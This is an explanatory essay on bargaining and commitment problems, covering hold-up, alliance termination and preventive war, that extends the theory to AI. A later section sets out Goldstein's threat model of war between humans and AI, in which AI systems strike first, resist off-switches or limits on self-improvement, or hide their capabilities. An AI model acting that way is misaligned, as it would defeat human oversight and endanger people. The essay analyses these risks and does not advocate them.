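The expectation that terms will be renegotiated can prevent a worthwhile investment. In the original case, A and B can each make 3 alone. Suppose B can spend 3 units on a machine that would raise their joint output from 12 to 16 but is useless outside the partnership. The machine adds 4 units and costs 3, so the pair should buy it. But once B has bought it, B can't recover the 3 units, and Nash's rule splits the 16 equally. B gets 8, which leaves 5 after paying for the machine, compared with 6 without it, so B doesn't buy it.

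Economists call this *hold-up*. One party bears the whole cost of an investment and expects the other to claim part of the gain afterwards. A could promise to let B keep all of the extra 4 units, which would leave B with 7 after costs and A with the same 6 as before. But A could break this promise once the machine was in place, so hold-up is a commitment problem. A contract would help if it covered every possible dispute, but few do. Baliga and Sjöström point out that economists have studied opportunism and incomplete contracts since at least Oliver Williamson's 1985 work, and that peace agreements have the same problems. Another possible solution is to put both workshops under one owner.

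A stronger A can make B more willing to invest. Suppose A could get 8 by leaving for another partner and the outside-option principle applies. A then gets 8 with or without the machine, so B keeps all of the extra output. Buying the machine raises B's income from 4 to 8, which more than covers its cost of 3. If the 8 were A's disagreement point instead, B would get only half of the extra output and still wouldn't buy the machine.

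Bargaining can also lead partners to invest in the wrong things. Under Nash's rule, A gains 2 units by raising its disagreement payoff from 3 to 7, even if it never works alone. A would give up as much as 2 units for an ability that adds nothing to what the pair produces. B has a reason not to specialise. If B gave up its general-purpose tools and could then make only 1 unit alone instead of 3, its share would fall by 1 unit, so specialising would have to bring it more than that. If both partners expect hard bargaining, they may each put a lot of resources into being able to work alone.

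### Punishments that both would rather cancel

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent retaliation kept both players cooperating. But retaliation gives each player 1 per round, and returning to cooperation would give each 3. A player who has just defected can suggest a fresh start, and the victim gains by agreeing. If both players expect this, the threat no longer deters defection.

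An agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if it doesn't rely on punishments of this kind. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a weak version of this condition in 1989, and Ligon and colleagues apply it to their village model. Roughly, the parties must never reach a point where both would do better by switching to what the same agreement prescribes for another situation. The party who carries out a punishment must therefore do well enough under it to refuse a fresh start.

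In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector could make amends by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. The defector gets 0 in that round and the victim gets 5, and then both go back to cooperating. If the defector refuses, the demand carries over to the next round. The victim has no wish to cancel this punishment. A player who defects would gain 2 now and lose 3 in the next round, so the threat works if the discount factor is at least 2/3. Permanent retaliation works with a discount factor as low as 1/2, but only if the victim would never agree to start again.

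The village arrangement can pass the same test. If a household refuses to help, its neighbour can move it to the worst terms it would still accept instead of cutting it off. Those terms are the best the neighbour can get, so the neighbour won't agree to a milder punishment.

A partner with poor alternatives has a harder time deterring cheating. Suppose A has an outside option of 7, B has one of 3, and they have settled on 7 and 5. B can threaten to end the partnership if A cheats, but B would then lose 2 units per round and A would lose nothing. A's share of 7 is just enough to make it stay. To deter cheating as well, B has to give A more than it could get elsewhere, so that A has something to lose. If A could grab 3 extra units once before leaving, and its discount factor were 0.9, B would have to give it at least 7.33 per round.

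### Do shifts in power lead to break-ups?

In the 12-unit example, partners should renegotiate when power shifts and separate only when there is no surplus left. Military alliances can be used to test this, because states sign them on a known date and often end them openly. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) studied 304 two-state alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 105 ended because a member broke a major term or withdrew early, which they call violation. Another 75 ended when the members replaced their main military obligations with different ones. The rest ran their course, ended when a member lost its independence, were still in force in 2001, or were replaced by a new treaty with the same main obligations.

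Leeds and Savun counted a member's power as changed if its share of world power, measured by a six-component index, had moved more than 10 per cent from its level when the alliance began. Such a change raised by 88 per cent the risk that the alliance would end early through violation or renegotiation. The risk here is the chance that an alliance ends at a given time if it has lasted until then. Thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent led to the same conclusion. The next table separates the two kinds of ending, with percentages calculated from their estimates.

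| | Change in risk of violation | Change in risk of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| A member's power has changed by more than 10% | +154% | +30% (not statistically significant) |
| A member forms a new alliance with an outsider | +119% | +520% |
| The alliance joins a major and a minor power | −59% | −46% |

Shifts in power therefore seem to lead to broken alliances more than to revised ones, which fits poorly with the view that partners will adjust their terms. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true difference between the two effects could be small. Leeds and Savun also counted only changes to the main military obligations, so if two allies kept their treaty but changed who paid for the bases, they would not have recorded a renegotiation. The version published in 2007, *Terminating Alliances*, again links changes in power to opportunistic violation.

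Leeds and Savun's data don't show that the stronger ally is the one that leaves. The two researchers counted both gains and losses in a member's power, because a state that grows stronger needs its ally less and one that grows weaker is less useful to its ally. They didn't try to establish who was responsible for each break-up, because former allies tend to blame each other.

Alliances between a major and a minor power were less likely to end in violation than alliances between states of the same rank. An agreement can evidently be stable despite a large difference in power if that difference existed when the two sides agreed on the terms. One explanation Leeds and Savun discuss is that the major power provides protection and gets something other than military help in return.

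Alliances are renegotiated more often after a member finds another ally, as one would expect if outside options gave states more bargaining power. But states may also look for new allies because they already want to leave, and Leeds and Savun think this inflates the apparent effect of new alliances on early endings. Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were more likely to end in violation. Leeds and Savun had expected the opposite, since the joint institutions would be expensive to replace.

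Talking openly about dissatisfaction may help. *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, a dissertation on alliances from 1945 to 2001, argues that alliances are more likely to break down when allies ignore a member's discontent. It finds that public requests for renegotiation push allies to change their terms. Stronger members may be more likely to make these requests, since a state that expects a refusal has less reason to ask in public.

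A foreign company in a joint venture may need its local partner at first because the partner knows the market, and then need it much less after a few years of working together. *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (Inkpen and Beamish, 1997) presents a theory, with illustrative cases, that shifts in bargaining power make such ventures unstable. It defines instability as a major change in the relationship that at least one partner regards as unplanned and premature, so a venture can be unstable without ending.

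*Structural Stability and Reconfiguration of International Joint Ventures* (1998) argues that the usual picture of fragile ventures can't explain why many last a long time, and it considers stabilising forces as well as destabilising ones. Counting the ventures that end wouldn't show how many were still worth keeping. A company that leaves after learning the market may have broken up a worthwhile partnership, or it may be in the same position as A with 9.5 units, where the two partners produce more apart.

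## Why might the declining partner end a good agreement early?

In the examples so far, the partner that grew stronger either demanded better terms or left. The partner losing power may also end the agreement, even while the terms are still good, because it expects them to get worse.

The declining partner should end a good agreement early only if it can secure something now that it won't be able to secure later. Losing power isn't enough on its own. In the 12-unit example, B can make 3 alone both now and later. However strong A becomes, it has to leave B at least 3 to keep B in the partnership, so B loses nothing by waiting to see what A offers. A junior accountant, by contrast, might be able to leave a firm this year with half its clients, but not in five years, when the clients have come to rely on the senior partner. Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in war, where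 a state secures a share of something by fighting for it.

### A promise the rising partner can't keep

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) shows that there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to fighting, and asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is the commitment problem.

Suppose A and B share a prize worth 1 in every period. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Either side can start a fight, which reduces each side's payoff by 0.5 once and gives the winner the whole prize from then on. B's chance of winning is 0.6 now, but it will fall to p next period and stay there.

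Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 to B and 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 to A. These add up to 9, so a peaceful deal that divides the full 10 can make both sides better off. For example, if B received 0.6 of the prize in every period, B would have 6 in total and A would have 4.

The trouble is that A won't keep to this deal. After the shift, B can get only 10p − 0.5 by fighting, so A has no reason to leave B with more than that. The most A can do to compensate B in advance is to give up the whole prize in the current period. Peace is therefore worth at most

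1 + 0.9(10p − 0.5) = 0.55 + 9p

to B, which is less than 5.5 if p is below 0.55. If p is going to be 0.4, peace is worth at most 4.15 to B, so B fights. A would happily promise to go on giving B 0.6 of the prize, but both of them know that A would cut this to 0.35 in the next period.

B has a commitment problem too. If B could bind itself to fight later unless it kept its 0.6, A would have to keep giving B that much, and B wouldn't need to fight now. But once B is weak, fighting is worth no more to it than accepting 0.35, so A won't believe the threat.

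Neither side in this example has misjudged the other's strength or aims. Fearon also points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had a lot of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it wouldn't have invaded.

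The expected fall in B's power is enough to explain why it attacks a partner that has always treated it well. B's goals are the same before and after it decides to fight, though an observer who saw the attack might conclude that B had become hostile or had been hostile all along.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning one that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. Fearon doesn't test this sweeping judgement about motives. Leeds and Savun's alliance data fit the theory, but they don't show whether it was the declining ally that broke the agreement.

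### Why speed matters

Even a small fall, from 0.6 to just under 0.55, is enough to start a war here because B would be worse off in every later period, while A has only one period in which to compensate B. If B's power declined more slowly, A would have more time to compensate it.

Suppose B's chance of winning will eventually fall to 0.3. If it falls all at once, peace is worth at most 3.25 to B, so B fights. The next table shows what happens if it falls by 0.05 per period instead. The last column gives the share of the prize B needs each period to be as well off as if it fought.

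| Period | B's chance of winning | Share B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 7 onwards | 0.30 | 0.25 |

B never needs more than the whole prize, so A can always offer enough to keep the peace. The shares A gives B are worth 5.5 to B in total, the same as fighting at the start, and A gets 4.5 instead of 3.5. A keeps giving B these shares because B is still strong enough at each step to make A worse off for refusing. When the decline stops, B's share drops to 0.25, and by then B can't get more by fighting.

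Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when the shift in power in a single period is larger than the surplus from not fighting. The shift is what the rising side could secure by fighting in the next period, discounted to the present, minus what it could secure by fighting now.

In the example, the surplus is 10 − 5.5 − 3.5 = 1, so under Powell's condition peace is impossible if B's chance of winning will fall below 0.45 in the next period. This threshold is lower than the 0.55 found earlier because Powell considers the most A could credibly promise, which is to keep only its own fighting value and let B have everything that peace saves. The earlier calculation assumed that A would keep all of those savings. If A and B shared them equally, B would fight when p was below 0.5. A generous bargaining convention therefore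 helps to preserve the agreement, but it cannot do so if p will fall below 0.45.

Powell's mechanism applies beyond war. It requires two parties who are dividing a stream of benefits and can't commit to future divisions. Each must also be able to lock in a share, at some loss, and the amount each can lock in must change over time. He finds the same structure in models of coups, civil wars and politicians who make a policy needlessly hard to change before their opponents take office. The accountant who leaves with half the clients is in much the same position, if the two partners together lose some business when they split.

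Fearon also applies this argument to surprise attacks. He compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each side has a 65 per cent chance of winning a prize of 1 if it attacks first, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. Each then needs at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking, so together they need 1.1, which is more than the prize. Powell explains that a side that decides not to strike gives its rival the chance to strike, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Repeated interaction doesn't help the gunslingers either, because the victim of a successful attack can't retaliate in the next round.

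Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same military technology until July of that year. He thinks such advantages more likely leave fewer peaceful deals available, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

### A laboratory test

Patience helps players cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes cooperation harder. If the discount factor in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the total prize would be worth only 2, and fighting now would be worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.7 to B. A could offer B all of the first period's prize, which is worth 1, so B would have no reason to fight however weak it was going to become.

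Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this prediction with 72 students. A computer paired them anonymously, and one member of each pair proposed how to divide a resource worth $1 per period. If the other accepted, they divided it that way. If the other refused, each paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. The proposer's chance of winning this lottery was 30 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent in every later one.

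Half of the students played a game with a 30 per cent chance of continuing after each period, and the other half played with a 70 per cent chance. In the shorter game, refusing immediately was worth 80 cents on average to the responder. The theory predicted that proposers would offer 73 cents and responders would accept. In the longer game, refusing was worth about $2.13, while accepting even the whole dollar was worth only $1.56, so responders should have refused every first offer.

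Each student played against everyone else in a session of 12, and then did so again. Tingley concentrates on the second time through, when the players had more experience:

| First-period offers | Refused in the shorter game | Refused in the longer game |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least half | 45% | 61% |

The theory predicted a jump from no refusals to universal refusal. Refusals did increase, but by much less. For all offers together, the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.08, one-tailed). It was significant at the 5 per cent level for offers of at least half, and clearer still for offers of 70 cents or more.

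Many of the refusals in the shorter game were sensible. Proposers offered only 63 cents on average, and a responder who expected hard bargaining later should have turned down anything below 73 cents. Proposers had offered 56 cents the first time through, so they were moving towards the predicted offer. In the longer game, more than a third of responders seem to have accepted offers that left them worse off than refusing would have, at least if proposers later used their full bargaining power. Some of these responders may have hoped that proposers wouldn't use it.

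Tingley varied how long the players could expect to interact, but the power shift was the same size in both games and always happened in a single step. The experiment therefore supports the claim about patience, but it doesn't test whether a slower shift would have prevented conflict. Players also often accepted a deal that they should have refused according to the theory, even though they had just read the rules and passed a quiz on them.

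### Bargaining over power itself

A could avoid the fight by limiting its growth so that B's chance of winning never fell below 0.55. B would then have no reason to attack. A would give up the whole prize in the first period and half of it afterwards, which would leave A with 4.5, compared with 3.5 if B attacked. A loses nothing by forgoing the extra growth, because B would never allow it to happen peacefully.

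Fearon mentioned this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011) modeled it formally in *Bargaining over power*. In his model, two states bargain over a territory in each of two periods. They can also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. When they can bargain over both, they never fight in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power isn't enough to explain a war, and that something must also have stopped the two sides from negotiating over power.

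States have negotiated over changes in their relative power. After the First World War, Britain had the world's largest navy, but the United States had a bigger economy and planned a fleet "second to none". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five countries and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France, Germany and their partners put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that Germany's economy could grow without frightening its neighbours.

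Chadefaux thinks such bargains are more common than they look, because states often hold back without any treaty if they expect a rival to react. In the eighteenth century, for example, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's. Chadefaux may well be right, but this makes the theory hard to test. Wars that begin with a pre-emptive attack are rare, which could be because states successfully negotiate over power or because few are ever tempted to attack first.

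The solution also has several limits, most of which Chadefaux sets out himself. A state can hand over ships but not knowledge, training or morale. He considers this less serious than it sounds, because a state needs material resources to use these advantages. Some capabilities also come in large units. A state's first nuclear weapon may change the balance of power so much that keeping it alarms the rival, while giving it up leaves the state exposed.

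An agreement is also harder to keep when the same thing provides both wealth and power, as territory and economic growth do, because A can't limit its power without becoming poorer. Fearon had found that two states could still avoid war by adjusting their shares over time, but Chadefaux shows that this depends on their being equally patient. If A cares less about the future than B does, A may refuse to give up enough now for B to feel secure later, and B may fight.

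Third parties can also make it harder for A to reassure B. If A disarms, it becomes weaker against C as well, and the loss to C may hurt A more than a war with B would. In Chadefaux's model of this case, two of the three states never interact and nobody can form an alliance, so it shows only that the problem is possible. Finally, a leader who gives up some of their country's power may face opposition at home. In 1930 somebody tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi after he signed a naval agreement that many on the right regarded as treason. Even if the leader survives, a successor may abandon the policy.

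All these results assume that each side can see how strong the other is. If A could secretly rebuild what it had given up, B would have less reason to trust the bargain.

### Could humans and AI end up in this position?

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He argues that the usual reasons for expecting rivals to settle their disputes may not hold between humans and AI.

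Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with humans' goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The systems wouldn't need a government of their own to be at war, because he counts any large-scale, sustained and violent conflict as a war, whether humans were fighting a single system, many copies of one, or a loose alliance. He thinks a civil war or a guerrilla war is possible.

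In Goldstein's argument, humans are the declining partner because he expects AI to keep improving. He expects this because more data and computing power have made language models predictably more accurate, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly help to improve AI, which could make progress much faster. If humans expect to be much weaker later, they may attack while they can still win, and AI systems that foresee this may attack first.

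The sudden jumps matter most because gradual change leaves time to arrange compensation. But the evidence for them comes from test scores, and Goldstein acknowledges that there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. A model might suddenly learn to solve a certain kind of problem without becoming much more dangerous. The danger could also increase greatly without any jump in scores.

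The restriction to human-level AI has to hold only when the two sides are choosing whether to fight, so it can be consistent with the prediction of rapid growth, even though systems that improve quickly wouldn't stay at human level for long. In the numerical example, B has a stronger reason to fight now if p is going to be 0, because B can then expect nothing after the first period. Rapid growth does make a lasting balance between two sides of similar strength less likely.

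Some possible bargains would change the balance of power. Humans might want AI systems to accept an off-switch or to stop improving themselves, and either would make the systems weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because any limited right to it would allow a limited shift in power. But an agreement can survive a shift that is small enough compared with the losses peace avoids. Both sides might accept a right to improve by a small amount each year, provided humans could check that the systems kept to the limit.

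The other main cause of war in Goldstein's account is disagreement about who would win. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources from fighting. Both sides would do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4. But if each side believes its own chance is 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no split can give both that much.

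The two sides could in principle compare what they know and correct their estimates, but Fearon explains that they often don't because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to fight more effectively. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its claims and because revealing its plans would have made winning less likely.

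Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between humans and AI. Nobody has seen a war between them, the weapons might be unfamiliar, and people have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions. But uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a settlement. If each side is rather pessimistic about its own chances, they will find it easier to agree. Goldstein recognises that he needs a reason for the two sides' estimates to conflict, and suggests that humans and AI may analyse the same evidence differently. He also thinks that humans may overestimate their chances and see no need to bargain, because they can't imagine AI as anything but an obedient servant.

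A war might also be harder to limit once it started. Goldstein models this choice as a game in which both sides get 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side prefers to hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too. Human enemies have sometimes limited wars by relying on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no territory or civilians, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in return. This would make a war more destructive, but not clearly more likely. In the earlier example, both sides are more willing to keep the peace when war is more damaging to both.

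Another objection follows from Chadefaux's argument. In Fearon's model, the declining state can stop its rival's growth only by fighting. But humans build AI systems and supply the chips and electricity they run on, so they may be able to slow the shift in power without a war. Goldstein similarly recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems.

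A country that slowed its AI development would reassure its citizens about AI but might fall behind a rival that didn't. If each country fears its rivals more than its own AI systems, none may be willing to slow down first, even if all would prefer a slower shift. AI systems might also have reasons to hide how capable they were, which would make any limit harder to enforce.

Goldstein's other proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, more trade between humans and AI, legal rights for AI systems, and even giving them a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. With more trade, both sides would lose more by fighting. In the numerical example, if B lost 2 from a fight instead of 0.5, fighting now would be worth 4 to B, and peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.9(10p − 2) = 9p − 0.8. B would then fight only if p was below about 0.53, compared with 0.55 before. The improvement is small because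 a more damaging fight also weakens B's threat to fight later, so A can offer B less once the shift has happened.

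## Do the partners' goals change, or only their conduct?

In the examples so far, partners behaved differently because payoffs or power had changed, and none of them came to want anything new. Game theory takes a player's payoffs as given, and those payoffs already include everything the player cares about. The theory can therefore explain why B leaves or fights, but not why B would stop caring about A.

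The prisoner's dilemma can show how a change of goals would affect conduct. Suppose A values each unit B gets w times as much as a unit A gets. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 3 units, so it is worth 3 + 3w to A. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5, because A gets 5 units and B gets nothing. If w is 0.8, mutual cooperation is worth 5.4, so A will cooperate with a cooperator even if they never meet again. If w falls to 0.5, it is worth only 4.5, and A would defect if they met only once.

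In a long partnership, B might never notice that A's goals had changed. With a w of 0.5, A needs a discount factor of at least (5 − 4.5)/(5 − 1.5), or about 0.14, to keep cooperating. With a w of 0, it needs at least 0.5. If A's discount factor is 0.9, A cooperates in all three cases. Goals can therefore change without conduct changing, and the reverse is also possible. B would see the change only when A no longer had a selfish reason to cooperate, for example in a meeting that both knew was their last.

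Another way to tell changed goals from changed conduct is to restore the old circumstances. If the miller matches the cheaper mill's price and the baker comes back, the baker's goals probably never changed. This test can mislead too. The village households described earlier keep their better terms after losing the advantage that won those terms, though their goals stay the same. A partner may also keep acting on something it learned about the other.

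### The same goal with different stakes

Partners can share a goal and still disagree about what to do. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents deliver medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All of them want the aid to arrive, but they also have secondary aims, such as publicity, political leverage or profit.

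Suppose the charity and the company each value a relief flight at 10, and the company pays for the fuel. While fuel costs 7 per flight, the company flies. If the cost rises to 12, the company stops, but the charity, which pays nothing, wants the flights to continue. The company still values a flight at 10, so it would fly again if the charity paid a little over 2 towards the fuel, whereas it would want the full 12 if it had stopped caring about the victims. The charity may nevertheless decide, because the flights stopped, that the company never cared.

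*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score such disagreements. The basic score is the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals in a particular area. The score for several areas is an average, weighted by how much the agents care about each one. The method therefore allows for two agents that agree completely in one area and clash in another, as the charity and the company agree on delivery but clash over cost.

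The score can also rise when nobody's goals have changed. Suppose each government wants its own citizens treated first. The score for that area is 0 if there are two aircraft, because both governments can have what they want, and 1 if there is only one. Kierans and colleagues' model takes the agents' goals, and how far those goals conflict, as inputs, so it measures how far apart the agents are but doesn't explain how the gap arose.

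### When both partners want a fair deal

In the earlier case where A could make 7 units alone, dividing the gains from cooperation equally gave A 8 of the 12 units and B 4. Dividing the output equally would give each 6. Both rules are defensible. If A sincerely believes in the first rule and B in the second, A will claim 8 units and B 6, which is 2 more than they have to divide. B will probably think A has become greedy, and A will probably think B is being unreasonable, although both want a fair deal as much as they ever did.

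People tend to favour whichever rule benefits them. The psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people what somebody should get for ten hours of work if another person had received $25 for seven. People who imagined they had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined they had worked the seven said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71 and equal total pay $25, so the first average was close to equal hourly pay and the second was about halfway between the two.

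*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments showing that this self-serving bias can prevent agreement. In one, pairs of people bargained over a simulated injury claim. When they learned which side they were on before reading the case materials, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake, so the difference must come from how people read the evidence once they had a side. The paper also reports that correcting the bias makes impasse less common.

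Professional negotiators also make self-serving judgments of fairness. Babcock and Loewenstein found this bias when they wrote to school board presidents and the heads of teachers' unions across Pennsylvania, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) studied laboratory bargaining in which failure to agree led to a strike that was costly for both sides, and found that the size of the two sides' biases strongly predicted how long the strike lasted. Negotiators can show the bias even without a personal stake. Earlier research had found that lawyers and law students make self-serving judgments on behalf of clients, and Stark and Milyavsky followed up with 468 students whom they randomly assigned to represent one side.

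A shift in power is likely to make the problem worse, because it gives the partners more rules to choose from. When A and B could each make 3 alone, dividing the output equally and dividing the gains equally both gave them 6 each. The two rules gave different splits only after A's alternative improved. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* models people with unequal outside options who have biased ideas of fairness and dislike unfair outcomes. In the model, bargaining breaks down when the person making the offer is unaware of their own bias. Presumably someone who knows about their bias expects the other side to see things differently, and offers more.

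All of this can happen without a change in either partner's goals, though it could lead to one. If B believes that A has cheated it, B may start to care less about how A fares, and better terms might then not be enough to repair the relationship.

### A joint plan that favours the better forecaster

Sometimes two parties agree from the start to a plan that will later serve one of them much better than the other. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

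If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet. It is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other plan would be better for one without being worse for the other.

A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's satisfaction can't carry out this plan. With equal weights, it would cut every cake in half, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that fixed weights are enough when the parties have the same beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that when beliefs differ, the weights generally have to change. The robot starts with a weight for each person and multiplies it by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot has observed.

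If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red, their new weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1, the same as the two forecasts. The robot now values giving Alice the whole cake at 0.9 × 30 = 27 and cutting it in half at 20, so it gives Alice the whole cake.

Suppose the robot can see several independent signs of the colour before it cuts the cake. If Alice thinks each sign has a 60 per cent chance of being red and Bob thinks 40 per cent, the weights shift more slowly than under the original forecasts, because the two disagree less. The robot gives Alice everything once her weight passes two-thirds.

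| Red signs so far | Alice's weight, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 | Robot's choice | Alice's weight, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Half each | 0.50 | Half each |
| 1 | 0.90 | All to Alice | 0.60 | Half each |
| 2 | 0.99 | All to Alice | 0.69 | All to Alice |

Alice may simply have been lucky. Even if Bob was right that the cake had only a 10 per cent chance of being red, it could still turn out red, and the robot would then give it to her.

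After seeing a red cake, Bob would take any alternative to the plan, because its value to him would have fallen from 27 to nothing. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) simulated the losing side's view with an agent that moves across a grid on behalf of two parties. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move will succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes one move in five will fail.

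When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 and then, after eight successes, turned towards goal 1. The second party had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so its weight relative to the first party's had fallen to about a sixth of its initial value. The second party expected the agent to reach goal 2 until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero at once. Desai and colleagues note that parties in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, but the parties could not do so in the simulation.

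If Bob can leave, the two can still bet, but for smaller stakes. Suppose three-quarters of a cake is worth 25, a quarter is worth 10, and whoever loses the bet could get 10 by leaving. The robot could then give the winner three-quarters and the loser a quarter. Beforehand, each would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than 27 but more than the 20 from an equal split. If the loser could get 20 by leaving, the two couldn't bet at all. As with the village households, a good outside option limits what the parties can promise each other.

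Bob could also refuse to share a robot in the first place. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) warns that parties who can't agree on how a shared system should behave may build separate ones that compete. States could end up in an arms race that leaves less time to make each system safe.

Alice and Bob want the same things throughout, but it is less clear whether the robot's goal changes. It follows the rule that they both chose, and in that sense its goal is constant. But the weight it gives to Bob's satisfaction falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after it sees the cake. If alignment means the weight that the robot currently gives to Bob's welfare, the robot has become less aligned with him. Someone who didn't know about the original agreement might well conclude that Alice had tampered with the robot.

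### What separate learning changes

Learning can change an agent itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's actions and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring actions more likely. If two interacting models each learn from their own score, each treats the other as part of its surroundings.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-source language models in this way on three games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall what they had read about it. In another, two players repeatedly divided hats, books and balls. The third added conversation. The models were inclined to cooperate at first, but the training made them greedy in all three games.

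The second game shows how much harm this did. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, while a book is worth 1 to A and 10 to B. Each player states what it wants, and if they ask for more of something than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests. If A asks only for the hats and B only for the books, each gets 100. If both ask for everything, each gets half of everything, worth 55. If only A asks for everything, A gets 105 and B gets 50.

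This is a prisoner's dilemma with very little to gain from defecting. If every round were like this one, permanent retaliation would sustain cooperation at any discount factor above (105 − 100)/(105 − 55) = 0.1. Each model nevertheless learned to take a little more from its partner, and both ended up with the lower payoffs typical of greedy play. Unequal gains can't explain this, because the game is symmetrical, and neither can a shift in power.

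The training also changed more than the models' incentives. Given the same game and instructions, the models would have cooperated more before training than after it, so restoring the old circumstances wouldn't bring back the old conduct. This makes it a better candidate for a change of goals than the earlier examples in this section. But greed in three games may be only a learned habit. To show that a model had acquired a greedy goal, researchers would need to find it pursuing its own gain in unfamiliar situations and by different means.

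Piche and colleagues also tested a method called Advantage Alignment, which accounts for the other player's learning. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result. Ordinary training encourages an action in proportion to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the partner's advantage by a discounted sum of the player's own past advantages.

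Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the player and 3 for its partner. Ordinary training discourages it. Now suppose the player gained 2 in the previous round, the discount factor is 0.9 and the second term has a strength of 1. The second term is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 4.86, so the total is 3.86 and the training encourages the action. If the player had lost 2 instead, the total would be −5.86 and the training would discourage the action. The model learns to be generous only when it has been doing well.

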